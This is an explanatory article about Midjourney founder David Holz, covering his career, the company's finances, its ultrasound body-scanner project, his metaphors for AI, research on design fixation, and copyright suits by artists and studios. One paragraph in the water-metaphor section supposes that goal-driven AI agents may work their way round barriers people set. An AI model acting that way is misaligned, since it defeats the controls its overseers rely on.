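# David Holz's public views on AI, imagination and Midjourney's mission

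## Who David Holz is and how Midjourney is run

David Holz is the founder and chief executive of Midjourney, the American company behind one of the most widely used image generators. An image generator is an AI model that makes pictures from a written description, called a prompt. Midjourney's models now make short videos as well. Since 2022 Holz has explained what he thinks the technology is, how it affects artists and how far anyone should police it, mostly in interviews, posts and long live question sessions with Midjourney users. Many of the remarks people still quote come from 2022, when the systems were much weaker, so the date of a remark matters. Midjourney has no outside investors, so Holz is more directly responsible than most technology executives when his company's actions don't match his statements.

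### From science fairs to Midjourney

Holz entered the Discovery Channel Young Scientist Challenge in 2001 and the International Science and Engineering Fair (ISEF) in 2006, according to *David Holz*, a profile by Society for Science, the American nonprofit that runs ISEF. He studied applied mathematics at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, worked as a contractor for NASA's Langley Research Center and did neuroscience research at the Max Planck Institute. He then left his PhD programme to co-found Leap Motion, now Ultraleap, and was its chief technology officer. The company sold hand-tracking devices that let people control computers with gestures. Holz founded Midjourney in 2021, and in 2026 he joined the board of trustees of Society for Science.

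Holz gave a looser account of his career in an August 2022 interview, The Verge's *‘An engine for the imagination’*. He described a design business in high school, a degree in physics and maths, and a PhD in fluid mechanics that he was working on alongside the NASA and Max Planck jobs. "I got overwhelmed at one point and put all those things aside," he said. He dated Leap Motion to around 2011 and said he ran it for 12 years, which cannot be right if he left to start Midjourney in 2021. Small slips like this are typical of Holz, who mostly explains himself in speech.

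### How an image generator works

An image generator learns from a huge collection of captioned pictures. Midjourney's is a diffusion model, the usual kind. During training, software adds random speckle to a picture, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that nothing recognisable remains. The model is given the speckled picture and its caption, and has to predict what speckle to remove. Over millions of examples, it learns which shapes, colours and textures tend to go with which words. To answer a prompt, the model starts from pure speckle and removes some at each step, guided by the words, until a picture is left. It fills in whatever the prompt leaves open with what its training made most likely.

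Midjourney has a default style, the look it gives a picture when nobody asks for a particular one. Holz told The Verge in 2022 that it leaned towards blues and oranges, and that vague prompts kept producing the same woman's face, which users named "Miss Journey". Nobody at the company knew which of its 12 training datasets the face came from. The company also shaped the style on purpose. Holz said a recent update had made everything look much better by using data on which generated pictures users liked, without adding more paintings.

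### A chat server that became a business

Midjourney began testing the technology in September 2021, and Holz says the team quickly found that people using it alone don't know what to ask for. They type "dog", get a dog and leave. In a group, someone follows "dog" with "space dog", someone else tries "Aztec space dog", and everyone sees the possibilities. So Midjourney put its generator on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, where users typed prompts in shared rooms and watched each other's results arrive. Pictures were public by default and privacy cost extra. Holz also sees this arrangement as a check on misuse.

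The community grew fast. Holz estimated roughly a million people in August 2022. *Discord’s Midjourney Deal Could Supercharge Its Revenue* (Clark) later reported almost 15 million users. According to *Midjourney* (Kayman and Segal, 2025), it was Discord's largest server by May 2025, with over 21 million members. *David Holz* (Pillay, 2025), a TIME profile, gave a figure of over 20 million users that August. Joining was free, so these totals are a poor guide to how many people pay.

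Subscribers fund Midjourney. In 2022, new users got 25 free credits and then chose a plan at $10 or $30 a month. Sacra, a firm that estimates private companies' finances, lists four plans from $10 to $120 and guesses that Midjourney has about 1.4 million paying subscribers.

Midjourney publishes no accounts, so every revenue figure is second-hand. Sacra puts annual revenue at $200 million for 2023, and Pillay gives a reported $300 million for 2024. For 2025, AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) and TBPN Digest's *Midjourney hits $500M ARR with zero outside funding* (2026) both give $500 million. The TBPN Digest piece, a news summary, credits part of the growth to a deal with Meta on undisclosed terms. If that is right, subscriptions are no longer Midjourney's only income. The $500 million fits Sacra's guess about subscribers, since 1.4 million people paying an average of $30 a month would bring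 in almost exactly that amount. It does not fit the customer count in Latka, a database that lists the same revenue with 100,000 customers, because each would have to pay $5,000 a year and the most expensive plan costs $1,440.

Staff figures are even less reliable. The company had about 10 people in August 2022. AI Magazine gave 131 in January 2026, and a month later it printed both 173 and "fewer than 50" in the same short entry. Latka lists about 107 for 2026. The company is very small for its income by any of these figures, but its exact size is hard to establish.

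### Why Holz wants no investors

Holz told The Verge in 2022 that he left Leap Motion because he was looking for "a different environment instead of a big venture-backed company". He said Midjourney was "not really financially motivated" and was under no pressure to go public. He wanted "a home for the next 10 years to work on cool projects". In a December 2024 post, he again said that he had wanted a home, not a company.

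By May 2026 he had a more hard-headed argument, which he made on stage at that year's ISEF. Society for Science's *Regeneron International Science and Engineering Fair 2026* (2026), the official programme, lists a conversation between him and the society's president, Maya Ajmera. According to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *David Holz on venture capital*, Holz said he spent his own money "until I was like negative $1,000", and that having none left is very motivating. He argued that founders who raise money can lose that motivation and become motivated to raise more instead. He said raising money is "very different than having a product that people are willing to ...".

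The accounts of a lab with no financial motive and a founder with an overdraft may both be true, because needing customers to survive is different from wanting to get as rich as possible. The 2026 account does suffer from survivorship bias, since Midjourney was profitable within a year, and science-fair finalists don't hear from founders who reached minus $1,000 with a product nobody bought. Timing also helped. In 2022 Holz said training an image model cost around $50,000 a run and took three to twenty runs to get right. As he pointed out, that is a lot for a university department, but a small company whose first users were already paying could afford it.

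In exchange, he got real freedom, because no investor can press him to sell and no share price falls when he announces something strange. He still answers to his subscribers, who can leave at a month's notice and have alternatives. In July 2026, Schonauer (2026) wrote in *Industry News*, citing the photography site PetaPixel, that Google and OpenAI had largely surpassed Midjourney in AI images. He also answers to the courts, where Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing the company over copyright. Carter (2026) reported in *Midjourney Thinks Hollywood Should Fess Up About Using AI* that the company was still fighting in the summer of 2026 over what evidence the studios must hand over. Since June 2026, he has also had to deal with medical regulators.

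### Midjourney Medical

In mid-June 2026, Holz announced that Midjourney was building a full-body medical scanner. *Midjourney, the AI image generator, is developing a full-body ultrasonic scanner* (Moon, 2026) calls it the company's first hardware project. Midjourney introduced the plan as "a little weird and a little crazy". Holz said that about 80 percent of the company still worked on image models.

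Midjourney's body scanner uses ultrasound. A person stands on a platform that sinks into a pool of water at about five centimetres a second, passing through a ring of tiny elements that each act as both speaker and microphone. These send sound through the body from every side and record what comes back. Sound changes as it crosses from fat to muscle to bone, so a cluster of computers can use the recordings to reconstruct each slice of the body, then stack the slices into a 3D map. Midjourney wants a scan to take no more than 60 seconds. It plans to put the scanners in spas, starting with one in San Francisco around the end of 2027, so that people can be scanned during a visit they already enjoy.

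The prototype is a long way from this. *Midjourney Medical*, the Latent Space newsletter's account of the launch event, reports that a team of about nine had scanned about a dozen people, and that a scan could take around 20 minutes. At the event, Holz spoke of eventually having 50,000 scanners do a billion scans a month. Each machine would have to complete a scan about every two minutes, day and night, which is possible at the target speed of 60 seconds per scan but not at the current speed.

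Imaging specialists liked the idea of Midjourney's body scanner better than the company's claims about it. Hart interviewed several of them in June 2026 for *Something's off with Midjourney's pivot to body scanners*. Mark Anastasio of Washington University in St. Louis found the scanner plausible, but saw "no current evidence" that such scans could match MRI. Scott Reeder of the University of Wisconsin pointed out that air and bone block sound, which makes the gut and pelvic organs hard to see. Matthew Davenport of the University of Michigan called the company's claims "wildly unsubstantiated". William Morrison of Thomas Jefferson University thought the project might be "more of a grift than a pivot".

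"Grift" seems too strong a word for a company that is spending its own money on a working prototype. But the specialists have a point about the comparison with MRI, and Midjourney partly conceded it. In its launch announcement, the company promised images that look "a lot like today's MRIs". But Tom Calloway, who heads the medical project, told Hart that the first scanner "won't be a replacement" for MRI or CT and would only map body composition, such as muscle and fat. Calloway said the company had confirmed with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that this counts as general wellness. The FDA has not cleared the device for diagnosis, as the radiology news site AuntMinnie noted at the launch in *Midjourney unveils planned ultrasound scanner with help from Butterfly*. Midjourney named regulation in its announcement as "the next limit" after the engineering.

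The scanner is the best example so far of what Holz's independence lets him do, but it may also become too expensive for him to stay independent. Butterfly Network, which supplies the ultrasound chips, disclosed in November 2025 that it expected up to $74 million from Midjourney over five years. Midjourney can easily afford that, about $15 million a year, on revenue of $500 million, and it says it can pay for the first spa itself. But at the launch, Holz estimated that thousands of spas would cost around $20 billion up front, or 40 years of the company's revenue. He speculated that a spa might earn back its cost in six months, but stressed that this was very uncertain. If it takes much longer, he will need to raise outside money or scale back the plan.

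There has been little news of the scanner since. Butterfly Network's *Delivered Record Revenue and Adjusted EBITDA Loss Above Guidance* (2026), its quarterly results of 30 July, lists the Midjourney partnership among the main reasons its US revenue rose, so work was evidently continuing. Holz promised a second-generation scanner by the end of 2026. Campbell's *Midjourney is buying horoscope app Co-Star* (2026) reported on 24 July that Midjourney was acquiring the astrology app and making the app's chief executive, Banu Guler, its Chief Design Officer. It seems unlikely that a board of venture capitalists would have approved both the scanner and the acquisition within six weeks of each other.

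### Office hours, and how far to trust the record

Much of what Holz thinks is public only because he spends hours talking to his users. In 2022 he told The Verge that he would "sit on voice for four hours with like 1,000 people" and answer questions. Midjourney has advertised these office hours, held live on Discord, as a weekly event with research news, audience questions, and talk about philosophy and creativity.

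The sessions are unscripted, and the record of them is incomplete. Users have posted recordings of some, which establish what Holz said. A YouTube channel called Midjourney Recap posted the session of 27 September 2023, and CEOInterviews has transcribed parts of it. For many other sessions, the most convenient source is a set of notes by users, such as Prompt FAQs' *Office Hours Notes* (2026), whose keeper warns that one editor sometimes corrects or adds to them. Such notes are decent evidence of which subjects came up and roughly what the answers were, but poor evidence of Holz's wording. They are also mostly about the product. The entry for 14 October 2026, for example, covers shared folders, style names and live previews on a test version of the website, and doesn't mention the future of humanity.

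Reporters occasionally repeat a remark from office hours, usually a release date, and release dates deserve the most caution. In autumn 2024, The Decoder's *Midjourney teases Version 7, 3D system, and external image editor* reported from office hours that the next model, originally due before that summer, would be ready in one to two months. Midjourney released it in April 2025.

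## Imagination as the mission, and what Holz thinks AI is

In 2022 Holz told several interviewers much the same thing, that Midjourney exists to "expand the imaginative powers of the human species". He uses "imagination" broadly, to mean picturing anything that isn't there, for any reason. He also spent much of those interviews saying what the mission was not.

He said it was not about art. "Imagination is sometimes used for art but it's often not," he told Forbes that September, as quoted in 80 Level's *Midjourney Founder On the Tool's Goal & Whether AI Will Replace Artists*. He added that people weren't using most Midjourney pictures professionally, or even sharing them. In his best example, from PC Gamer's interview that year, *One day consoles will have a 'giant AI chip'*, Holz recalled asking someone why they were making pictures of "Maltese dogs in heaven" and being told that their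 dogs had just died. Few grieving owners would have commissioned a painter, so this looks like a need that the art world wasn't meeting.

Holz also denied that the aim was to replace people. He told PC Gamer to expect a "proliferation of the visual means to express yourself", with more opportunity than before. But in the same conversation he predicted that game studios would use AI to make textures, terrain and characters, and said that even ten minutes per character would be much faster than normal production. This would ordinarily count as automating creative work, and studios that buy the tool don't have to share Holz's goal, even if he is sincere about it.

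Holz said Midjourney's goal was to "make humans more imaginative", not to build "imaginative machines", in the wording 80 Level took from Forbes. He told PC Gamer, "We're not trying to build God". This distinction is harder to maintain than it looks, because Holz also asked The Verge what it means "when computers are better at visual imagination than 99 percent of humans", and a computer like that is an imaginative machine. He can still consistently say that Midjourney builds one for the people who use it, and that the machine has no purposes of its own. "All the ego and will and stories — that's us," he said.

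### Imagining together

Holz uses the "Aztec space dog" that users reached together on Discord to illustrate what it would mean to expand someone's imagination. Nobody has to think of the whole thing, because each person sees a finished picture, changes one word and passes the result on. The machine shows every suggestion quickly enough for the next person to react to it. Holz called this "augmented imagination", an environment where people could learn and play with a new capacity.

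Holz described Midjourney's users to The Verge as "a hive mind of people, super-powered with technology". He said their borrowing from each other was producing "aesthetic accelerationism", a rapid turnover of visual styles, and insisted that these were human styles and not AI ones.

The dog story is a believable account of how beginners learn what to ask for, but it is much weaker evidence about variety. A million people copying each other's prompts might branch out in many directions, or they might settle on whatever had recently drawn the most praise. They were also all using one model that tended to produce certain colours and faces, so some of the new "human" look must have come from the model.

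### The engine argument

Many people hear that a machine imagines better than they do and conclude that human imagination is finished. Holz's answer in August 2022 was a comparison with transport. Laid out in steps, it goes like this:

1. Cars are faster than people.
2. People still walk.
3. So people don't give up an activity just because a machine outperforms them at it.
4. Image generators will outperform almost everyone at visual imagination, and people will go on imagining anyway.

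Steps 1 and 2 are true, and they refute the claim that being outperformed always ends an activity. But walking is a very favourable example, because nearly everyone has to walk every day, even people who own cars. Horse riding used to be an ordinary way to travel, but once engines took over, it survived mostly as a hobby, and far fewer people can do it now. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, but millions of people still play because winning a game was never useful.

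So a skill can survive when few people need it, provided that enough of them enjoy it or can't avoid it. Ordinary imagining probably meets both conditions, since people picture things whenever they read a novel or wonder whether a sofa will fit. The trained ability to invent and compose a picture is more at risk, because it takes years to acquire and many people acquire it in the hope of being paid. Holz's best support is a remark from office hours on 4 October 2023, transcribed in CEOInterviews' *David Holz on AI product strategy*. He predicted that "the joy of using the thing" would matter more than productivity, because creative work involves flow and play. If he is right, visual imagination could survive as chess has. But a chess player who loses to a computer is still practising chess, while someone who types prompts is practising describing and choosing, which may or may not preserve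 the older skill.

There is a bigger gap between the argument and the mission, because Holz promised to expand human imagination and the engine argument supports only the claim that people won't stop using it. Cars didn't make people better walkers, but they let people reach places they couldn't have walked to. Holz said, "An engine has nowhere to go, but people have places to go," and he seems to have the same kind of expansion in mind, in which a person uses a machine to make pictures they wouldn't have reached alone.

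But Holz had said earlier in the same interview that "most people don't know what they want". People who use an image generator without knowing what they want tend to get whatever the training data and the default style make most likely. This problem is sharper in the games he envisions. He told PC Gamer he hoped that within ten years there would be no fixed content, because machines would generate everything on the fly, and the barrier between consuming and creating would disappear. A player might steer such a game like a lucid dreamer, or might just watch it.

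### Whether generators widen or narrow people's ideas

Early evidence suggests that AI image generators can worsen design fixation, the tendency of designers to get stuck on the first idea they see, even though the tools can produce endless alternatives. *FocusGen* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues in which people using AI image generators came up with fewer and less varied ideas than people using traditional sources of inspiration.

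Later work complicates that result without overturning it. *Inkspire* (2025), which introduces a sketch-based design tool, reviews the experiments and finds that they contradict each other on fixation, although many suggest that AI helps people produce more ideas. Polished images may contribute to fixation. Older design research found that people fixate more on highly finished images than on rough sketches, presumably because a sketch still looks open to change. If so, this is a particular problem for Midjourney, because Holz wanted even a lazy one-word prompt to produce a beautiful image.

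Sun (2025) reports in *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* that text and image generators also show fixation, which limits how new and varied their output is. A user can therefore end up with narrow results by clinging to the first good picture, or by asking for ten more and getting ten similar ones.

Holz had a reply to the second problem, though he gave it when The Verge asked about bias. He said it had never been easier to make an image with whatever diversity you want, because "you just use the word". *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (2025) comes close to testing this. In a one-hour Zoom session, participants tried to make a set of images more varied, either with prompts alone or with Varif.ai, a tool for checking and adjusting variety. Nine of them had never used an image generator, and the rest had used one only a few times.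 On a computed measure of diversity, the original images scored 0.35, those made with prompts alone scored 0.45, and those made with the tool scored 0.65.

Words helped, but only a third as much as the tool. Persistence doesn't explain the difference, as people went through about the same number of rounds either way (3.7 with the tool and 3.5 without). The main reservation is that the measure covers only the pictures on the screen, and a varied set of pictures doesn't prove that anyone had a new idea.

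*POET* (2025), a study of a tool that automatically expands a user's prompts, has some evidence about the ideas themselves. People who got the kind of variety they had hoped for immediately thought of further kinds. One participant, who was designing an advertisement for a coffee machine, was pleased to see both elderly and teenage customers and at once wanted to see them using the machine in different places and for different purposes. This is the same pattern as the Aztec space dog, except that the software supplied the surprises instead of other people on Discord. Some participants didn't respond this way because they had no wish to depart from the norm.

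The most controlled of these experiments used stories instead of pictures. For *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), whose title gives its conclusion, researchers had an AI invent 300 plots while playing ten different characters. They then randomly assigned 100 people to write an eight-sentence story with no AI help, the option of one plot, or the option of up to five. They analysed 97 stories, 32 or 33 from each group, after dropping three people from the no-AI group who reported using AI anyway. Using different characters addresses a likely cause of sameness, that everyone normally gets suggestions from a model writing in the same voice. That mechanism plausibly applies to pictures too, but it would be rash to assume that the result does.

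This suggests that an image generator's effect on people's imagination depends on what the software shows them and when. None of it supports the idea that a better generator expands imagination by itself.

Max Kreminski, who directs Midjourney's Storytelling Lab, made much the same argument in 2025 at Upper Bound, a conference in Edmonton run by the Canadian AI institute Amii. According to Amii's *Creative AI* (2025), Kreminski described a "dearth of the author", a pun on Roland Barthes's essay about the death of the author. The user contributes little, strong biases in the training data fill the gap, and the results come out alike and don't feel like the user's own. This is a fairly exact description of what happens when someone types "dog" into Midjourney, so it is to the company's credit that an employee could say it in public.

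Kreminski's remedy, "lensing the imagination", is to design interfaces that draw out what a person wants and help refine it, instead of relying on a text box. A tool might have separate phases for exploring ideas and narrowing them down, let people shape an image by gesture, or move ideas quickly back and forth between words and pictures. *FocusGen* objects that tools that build options from the user's own input keep the user within ideas they already have. It instead simulates a focus group of varied AI characters, whose reactions may contradict the designer. Holz's crowded Discord rooms did something similar in 2022 with real people, since strangers often want things you would never have asked for. His hunch about groups holds up better here than his claim that the right word is enough.

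### The water argument

Holz doubted the engine comparison even as he made it. He told The Verge that he once generated 40,000 pictures of creatures and environments in a few minutes, then spent four hours looking through them. "I felt like I was drowning," he said. AI no longer felt like an engine to him, and after a few weeks of thinking about it he decided it was like water.

Holz argued that AI is dangerous in the way water is, since people can drown in water although it has no intent to harm them. He thinks people mistakenly see AI as a tiger, an adversary that might eat them. An adversary needs a will, he reasoned, and AI "has no will, it has no spite". People have lived with the danger of water by learning to swim, building boats and damming rivers for electricity, and they are far better off than they would be without it. Holz concluded that people should learn to use AI too, and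 that the chance of drowning "doesn't mean we should ban water".

The claim about will was true of Midjourney's generator, which produced a picture and stopped. As Holz said, it remembered nothing else it had made, and it had no goals. But he was describing "what AI is", and the claim no longer holds for AI in general. By 2026, companies were running AI agents that pursue a goal through long tasks, choosing their own steps and trying something else when one fails.

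Holz's comparison of AI to water fails for agents, even if they feel no spite and don't want things the way a tiger does. Water is manageable because it doesn't plan. An engineer can work out how hard a river will push on a dam, and the river won't search for a way to get the dam opened. A system that picks its actions to reach a goal may respond to a barrier by finding a way round it, whether or not it feels anything. People dealing with such a system have to think about what it will try next, as they would with a tiger.

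Even for image generators, AI's lack of a will is a weak argument against banning it. Asbestos has no will either, and dozens of countries have banned it. Banning water would be absurd because water is enormously beneficial and impossible to ban, so Holz needs to show that AI's benefits are comparable, but his metaphor assumes this.

The water metaphor also makes AI sound like something people found rather than made. When the interviewer asked whether Midjourney was a new source of water, Holz laughed and said, "that's a little scary when you say it that way". He then said that humanity as a whole had "discovered a new source of water" and that Midjourney was "making surfboards rather than making water". But Midjourney trains its own models, which in his metaphor counts as making water.

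### From imagination to "what do we want to become?"

In the October 2023 office hours, Holz extended his hopes for people from imagination to intelligence. He argued that people and groups are already smart, so improving them is probably easier than building "something that's really smart from scratch". He added, according to CEOInterviews' *David Holz on AI development philosophy*, that Midjourney would try to "make everyone super smart". This is his clearest case for augmentation, which means using AI to extend what people can do instead of building machines to replace them. His judgement about which is easier looks much less plausible now, because AI systems have improved enormously since 2023 and nobody has a method for making everyone super smart. Augmentation could still be the better goal, even if it is harder.

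By May 2026, when he spoke at the International Science and Engineering Fair, Holz sounded less sure that people would come through unharmed. In an answer that appears in CEOInterviews' *David Holz on AI ethics*, he said the most dangerous outcome would be for people to build powerful and beautiful things and in the process "believe less in the beauty and power of ourselves". He had said in 2022 that he wasn't trying to build God, but in this answer he said people would ideally build "angelic" things while "becoming angelic ourselves".

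In his 2022 engine argument, Holz took it for granted that people would keep imagining, as they keep walking, but his 2026 remark describes how they might stop. Someone who decides that their own drawings are pointless won't practise, and then their drawings really will get worse. His proposed answer was to use the tools "to sort of make ourselves more ambitious and more confident", a quotation that the collection *Lessons from David Holz* takes from captions of the talk.

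He also gave people something to be confident about. In the transcript in CEOInterviews' *David Holz on labor market*, he said computers will be best at repetitive work, whereas "what is right, what is beautiful" still has to be figured out. That is hard to reconcile with his 2022 figure of 99 percent, unless imagining a picture and judging whether it is any good are separate abilities. They may be, but Midjourney improved its model in 2022 by training it on which pictures users liked, so the company was already teaching a machine at least a statistical version of what people find beautiful.

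At the same event Holz said he would like people to reach "something I call the aesthetic singularity". *Lessons from David Holz* records the phrase without explaining it. "Singularity" usually refers to a point at which AI improves so fast that nobody can foresee what comes after. Holz may mean a similar runaway change in beauty, a grander version of the "aesthetic accelerationism" he saw on Discord in 2022, but that is a guess.

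CEOInterviews reports that in May Holz said he favoured investing in fusion and space-based solar power, or even using satellites to block 1 percent of sunlight and control the Earth's temperature. He put innovation before conservation. He also said that "what do we want to become?" is a more interesting question than what people want to build.

A month later, Midjourney opened the announcement of its body scanner with the same question, "what do we want to become?" The wider ambition wasn't entirely new. In 2022 Holz told The Verge that Midjourney would be a "wide and diverse research lab" with reflection and coordination among its themes as well as imagination. But it is hard to think of a project that the new question would rule out, while the old mission gave outsiders something to check, because researchers can measure whether people who use a generator have more varied ideas.

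The June announcement also presents AI very differently from the 2022 interviews, in which Holz compared it to an engine and a river. It describes people discussing their scans with "doctors, nutritionists, coaches, trainers, and AI friends". Either the phrase is loose marketing, or Midjourney now expects people to treat AI as a companion, and Holz's earlier metaphors no longer fit.

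## Artists' work, consent and livelihoods

Artists complain that Midjourney used their pictures without permission, that this broke the law, and that the tool takes paid work away from them. Some of these complaints can be true when others are not, though people tend to argue about them all at once. For example, a court could find that Midjourney's use of an illustrator's pictures was lawful even though the illustrator never agreed to it, and the illustrator could still lose half a year's commissions to the tool.

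### Whether artists agreed

Holz didn't claim that artists had consented to the use of their work. When The Verge asked him in August 2022 where Midjourney's training data came from, he answered, "pretty much the internet", and said developers were grabbing everything they could because nobody knew yet which data mattered. He was blunter with Forbes that September. According to Digital Camera World's *Midjourney founder basically admits to copyright breaching and artists are angry*, he called the dataset "just a big scrape of the Internet", said that everyone in the field used the same open collections, and added, "We weren't picky."

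Forbes also asked whether artists could opt out. They couldn't, and Holz explained that there was no real way to "get a hundred million images and know where they're coming from", as quoted by 80 Level. He said it would be "cool" if pictures carried data about their copyright owner, but "that's not a thing; there's not a registry".

Much of the criticism of the interview came three months later, when it spread among artists on Twitter. On 20 December 2022 one artist accused Holz of lying, because every piece they processed in Photoshop carried embedded copyright and contact details, but conceded that not every picture online has them. Holz was wrong to say that such metadata doesn't exist, but right that it falls well short of a registry, since many pictures never carry it and many websites remove it on upload.

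He also understated what the open collections contained. The artists who are suing Midjourney have focused on LAION, a family of public datasets that list each picture's web address and caption. The address can help identify a picture's owner, though it doesn't prove ownership. If it leads to an illustrator's own portfolio site, finding the owner takes about a minute.

If Holz was right that nobody could trace all the owners of those hundred million pictures, then nobody could have trained on all of them with permission. That doesn't make it acceptable to train on them without permission, because a company can use fewer pictures. Adobe did roughly this with Firefly, the image generator it launched in 2023 and trained largely on stock pictures it had licensed. A lab of ten people might have ended up with a worse product that way in 2022, but it isn't obvious why artists should bear the disadvantage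 instead of the lab.

Holz could make a better argument from the same facts by comparing image generators to search engines, which copy billions of web pages without asking anyone. Few people object, because search would be impossible otherwise and it sends readers back to the pages. So the difficulty of asking does help justify a use that benefits the public and barely hurts the owners. But an image generator doesn't send anyone back to the artist, and artists dispute that it barely hurts them.

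### The missing opt-out

Holz told The Verge in August 2022 that Midjourney didn't yet have a process for artists to opt out, either by having their work removed from training data or by having their names blocked in prompts, but that it was "open to it." In September he told Forbes that the company was looking into it, and that the challenge was deciding on the rules and checking that a person was the artist and wasn't "just putting their name on it". More than four years later, Midjourney does not appear to have introduced a public opt-out of either kind.

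Checking who is making a request is a real problem for training data, since a prankster or a rival could ask for someone else's pictures to be removed. It is a much smaller problem for artists' names. Midjourney was already blocking words in 2022 to keep gory pictures off the service, and blocking artists' names the same way would not require tracing any pictures. If the company occasionally blocked a name on a false request, users would lose very little.

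Blocking an artist's name is only a partial remedy, because the model has still learned from the artist's work and users can describe the style in other words. Removing pictures from the training data affects only models trained afterwards. With either kind of opt-out, artists also have to find out about every company and apply to each one. Still, a name block would have taken little effort and Midjourney had the means to add one, so technical difficulty is a poor explanation for its absence.

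### The art student and the list of names

Holz also answered the question of consent by saying that artists didn't mind. He told The Verge in August 2022 that artists in Midjourney's community were "universally positive", and that the famous ones all compared Midjourney to an art student with its own style. By his account, they likened putting an artist's name in a prompt to asking the student for something inspired by that artist, and said artists generally like to inspire people. Holz said the most common request from artists was for Midjourney to get better at "stealing their styles", so that they could use it in their own work.

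The interviewer replied that there was surely a "huge self-selection bias", because an artist who hates image generators is unlikely to spend time in Midjourney's Discord. Holz didn't dispute this. He said the dataset didn't contain that many artists so far, and that those it did contain had told the company they didn't feel intimidated. That evidence has the same bias, and asking more members wouldn't remove it.

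The comparison with a student has some merit, since students learn by studying other people's pictures without permission and aren't expected to pay a fee. But a student takes years to absorb a few styles and can then fill a few commissions a month, whereas an image generator can imitate thousands of artists for millions of customers at once. An artist can reasonably welcome the student and object to the generator. Holz's version of the comparison also depended on Midjourney's default style. He said other generators might be different because they tried to make "the exact thing", while Midjourney's pictures really did look like a student's. He was describing the models of 2022, and film studios later accused Midjourney of producing close copies of their characters.

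In November 2023 the artists suing Midjourney filed documents listing 20,000 artist names and styles that its generator could imitate. Ivanova (2024) reported in *Andy Warhol's Factory made a fortune off other people's work* that the list went viral around the new year. Jon Lam, a video game artist, complained that artists had been "dehumanized to styles". The artists' complaint also quotes Holz telling users on Discord that they were going to get their "mind blown by this style feature".

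This makes Holz's other remarks harder to accept, though it doesn't refute the art student comparison, since a student can be a very good mimic. He had described a company that scraped indiscriminately and picked up relatively few artists' work, but Midjourney was promoting imitation as a feature, and the list ran to thousands of names. The list also weakens his excuse about tracing owners. It included dead artists such as Andy Warhol, but also living ones such as Shepard Fairey, who made the best-known Obama poster. A company that can list a living artist's name as a style can write to that artist, even if it does not know who took the other 99 million pictures.

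### What US law protects

US copyright covers particular works, not styles. Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard law professor, told Ivanova that plenty of image editing software has a "Warholize" button, and that people hadn't considered this a problem before generative AI. She thought the list of names changed little, because everyone already knew that Midjourney had copied a lot of material. The dispute is over whether the copying was fair use, a doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the use (especially whether it makes something new), the kind of work copied, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

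Pillay reported in August 2025 that Midjourney denies wrongdoing and claims fair use for both its training and the pictures its users make. It needs a separate defence for each, because a court could allow a model to be trained on film stills but not allow the company to supply subscribers with near-identical ones.

### The artists' case

The artists' class action, *Andersen v. Stability AI*, began in January 2023 and is named after the cartoonist Sarah Andersen. Judge William Orrick dismissed every claim against Midjourney that autumn but allowed the artists to try again, according to Crowell & Moring's *California Federal Court Trims Lawsuit Against Stability AI, Midjourney, and DeviantArt* (2023). They returned with more plaintiffs and the list of names. In August 2024, Orrick let copyright and trademark claims against Midjourney go ahead, according to Robertson's *Artists' lawsuit against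 Stability AI and Midjourney gets more punch*.

With the trademark claims, the artists are trying to get round the rule that nobody can copyright a style. In the *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), a court filing from January, they accuse Midjourney of misappropriating their "trade dress", a distinctive look by which buyers recognise who made a product. They also argue that Midjourney confused people about whether the artists endorsed it. The list of names could matter a good deal to the endorsement claim, since it shows the company using artists' identities as well as their pictures. The trade dress claim looks harder to win, because the artists have to persuade a court that people see a way of painting as a sign of who is selling the picture.

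The artists want to represent a class that they believe has millions of members. The companies reply that the artists' situations differ too much for one case to cover them all. If the companies are right, most artists would have to sue individually, which few could afford. This procedural argument may therefore matter as much as fair use.

On 28 September 2026, Judge Orrick postponed the hearing on class certification and summary judgment (whether he can decide claims without a trial) to 29 September 2027. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) notes that this was the second extension of the year and that the case has no trial date. Orrick wrote that he did not expect to grant any more extensions.

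### The studios' case

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney on 11 June 2025. Radel-Cormann (2025), in *[US] Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney*, calls it the first case by major Hollywood studios against a generative AI company, and cites the prompt "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie" as an example of what the studios object to. Their complaint about the generator's output is simpler than the artists', because copyright does protect a distinctive character. They argue that Midjourney infringed both by copying their characters in training and by distributing copies to subscribers. Warner Bros. filed a similar suit in September 2025, and the court has since combined the two cases.

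In July 2026 Midjourney tried to narrow the case by asking the judge to dismiss the claim of contributory infringement, which would make it responsible for its users' copying. It relied on *Cox v. Sony*, a Supreme Court decision from March that limited the liability of internet providers. Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026) summarises its argument that nothing shows Midjourney encouraged users to make infringing pictures. The studios replied in August that companies which intentionally promote infringement are still liable, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The judge had not ruled by mid-October. Dismissing the claim would leave the claims about Midjourney's own copying in place.

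Midjourney has also demanded that the studios disclose how they use AI themselves, Grant (2026) reported in *Midjourney strikes back*. If Disney's artists rely on generators trained in the same way, that would be embarrassing and might help Midjourney argue that the practice is normal, but it wouldn't show that the practice is lawful. In June a magistrate judge refused to make the studios hand over prompts that hadn't produced the pictures in their complaint, a ruling that *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026) describes as significant. Midjourney presumably wanted the failed prompts to show how hard someone has to try to get a copy.

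The studios got much more when, on 29 September 2026, the magistrate judge approved an agreement under which Midjourney must copy all the image and video data behind versions 4 to 8 of its image model, and behind its video model, into storage that the studios' lawyers control. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026), the material includes captions and metadata, and a named person must swear that Midjourney left nothing out. Holz said in 2022 that nobody could know where a hundred million pictures came from, but some of the owners will now be able to look for their own.

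### Other rulings on AI training

The same three studios are suing MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo AI. On 22 May 2026 a judge in the same California district court let the case proceed, finding it plausible that near-perfect likenesses of famous characters infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026). The ruling is a bad sign for Midjourney's defence of its outputs, though it does not decide whether MiniMax infringed copyright.

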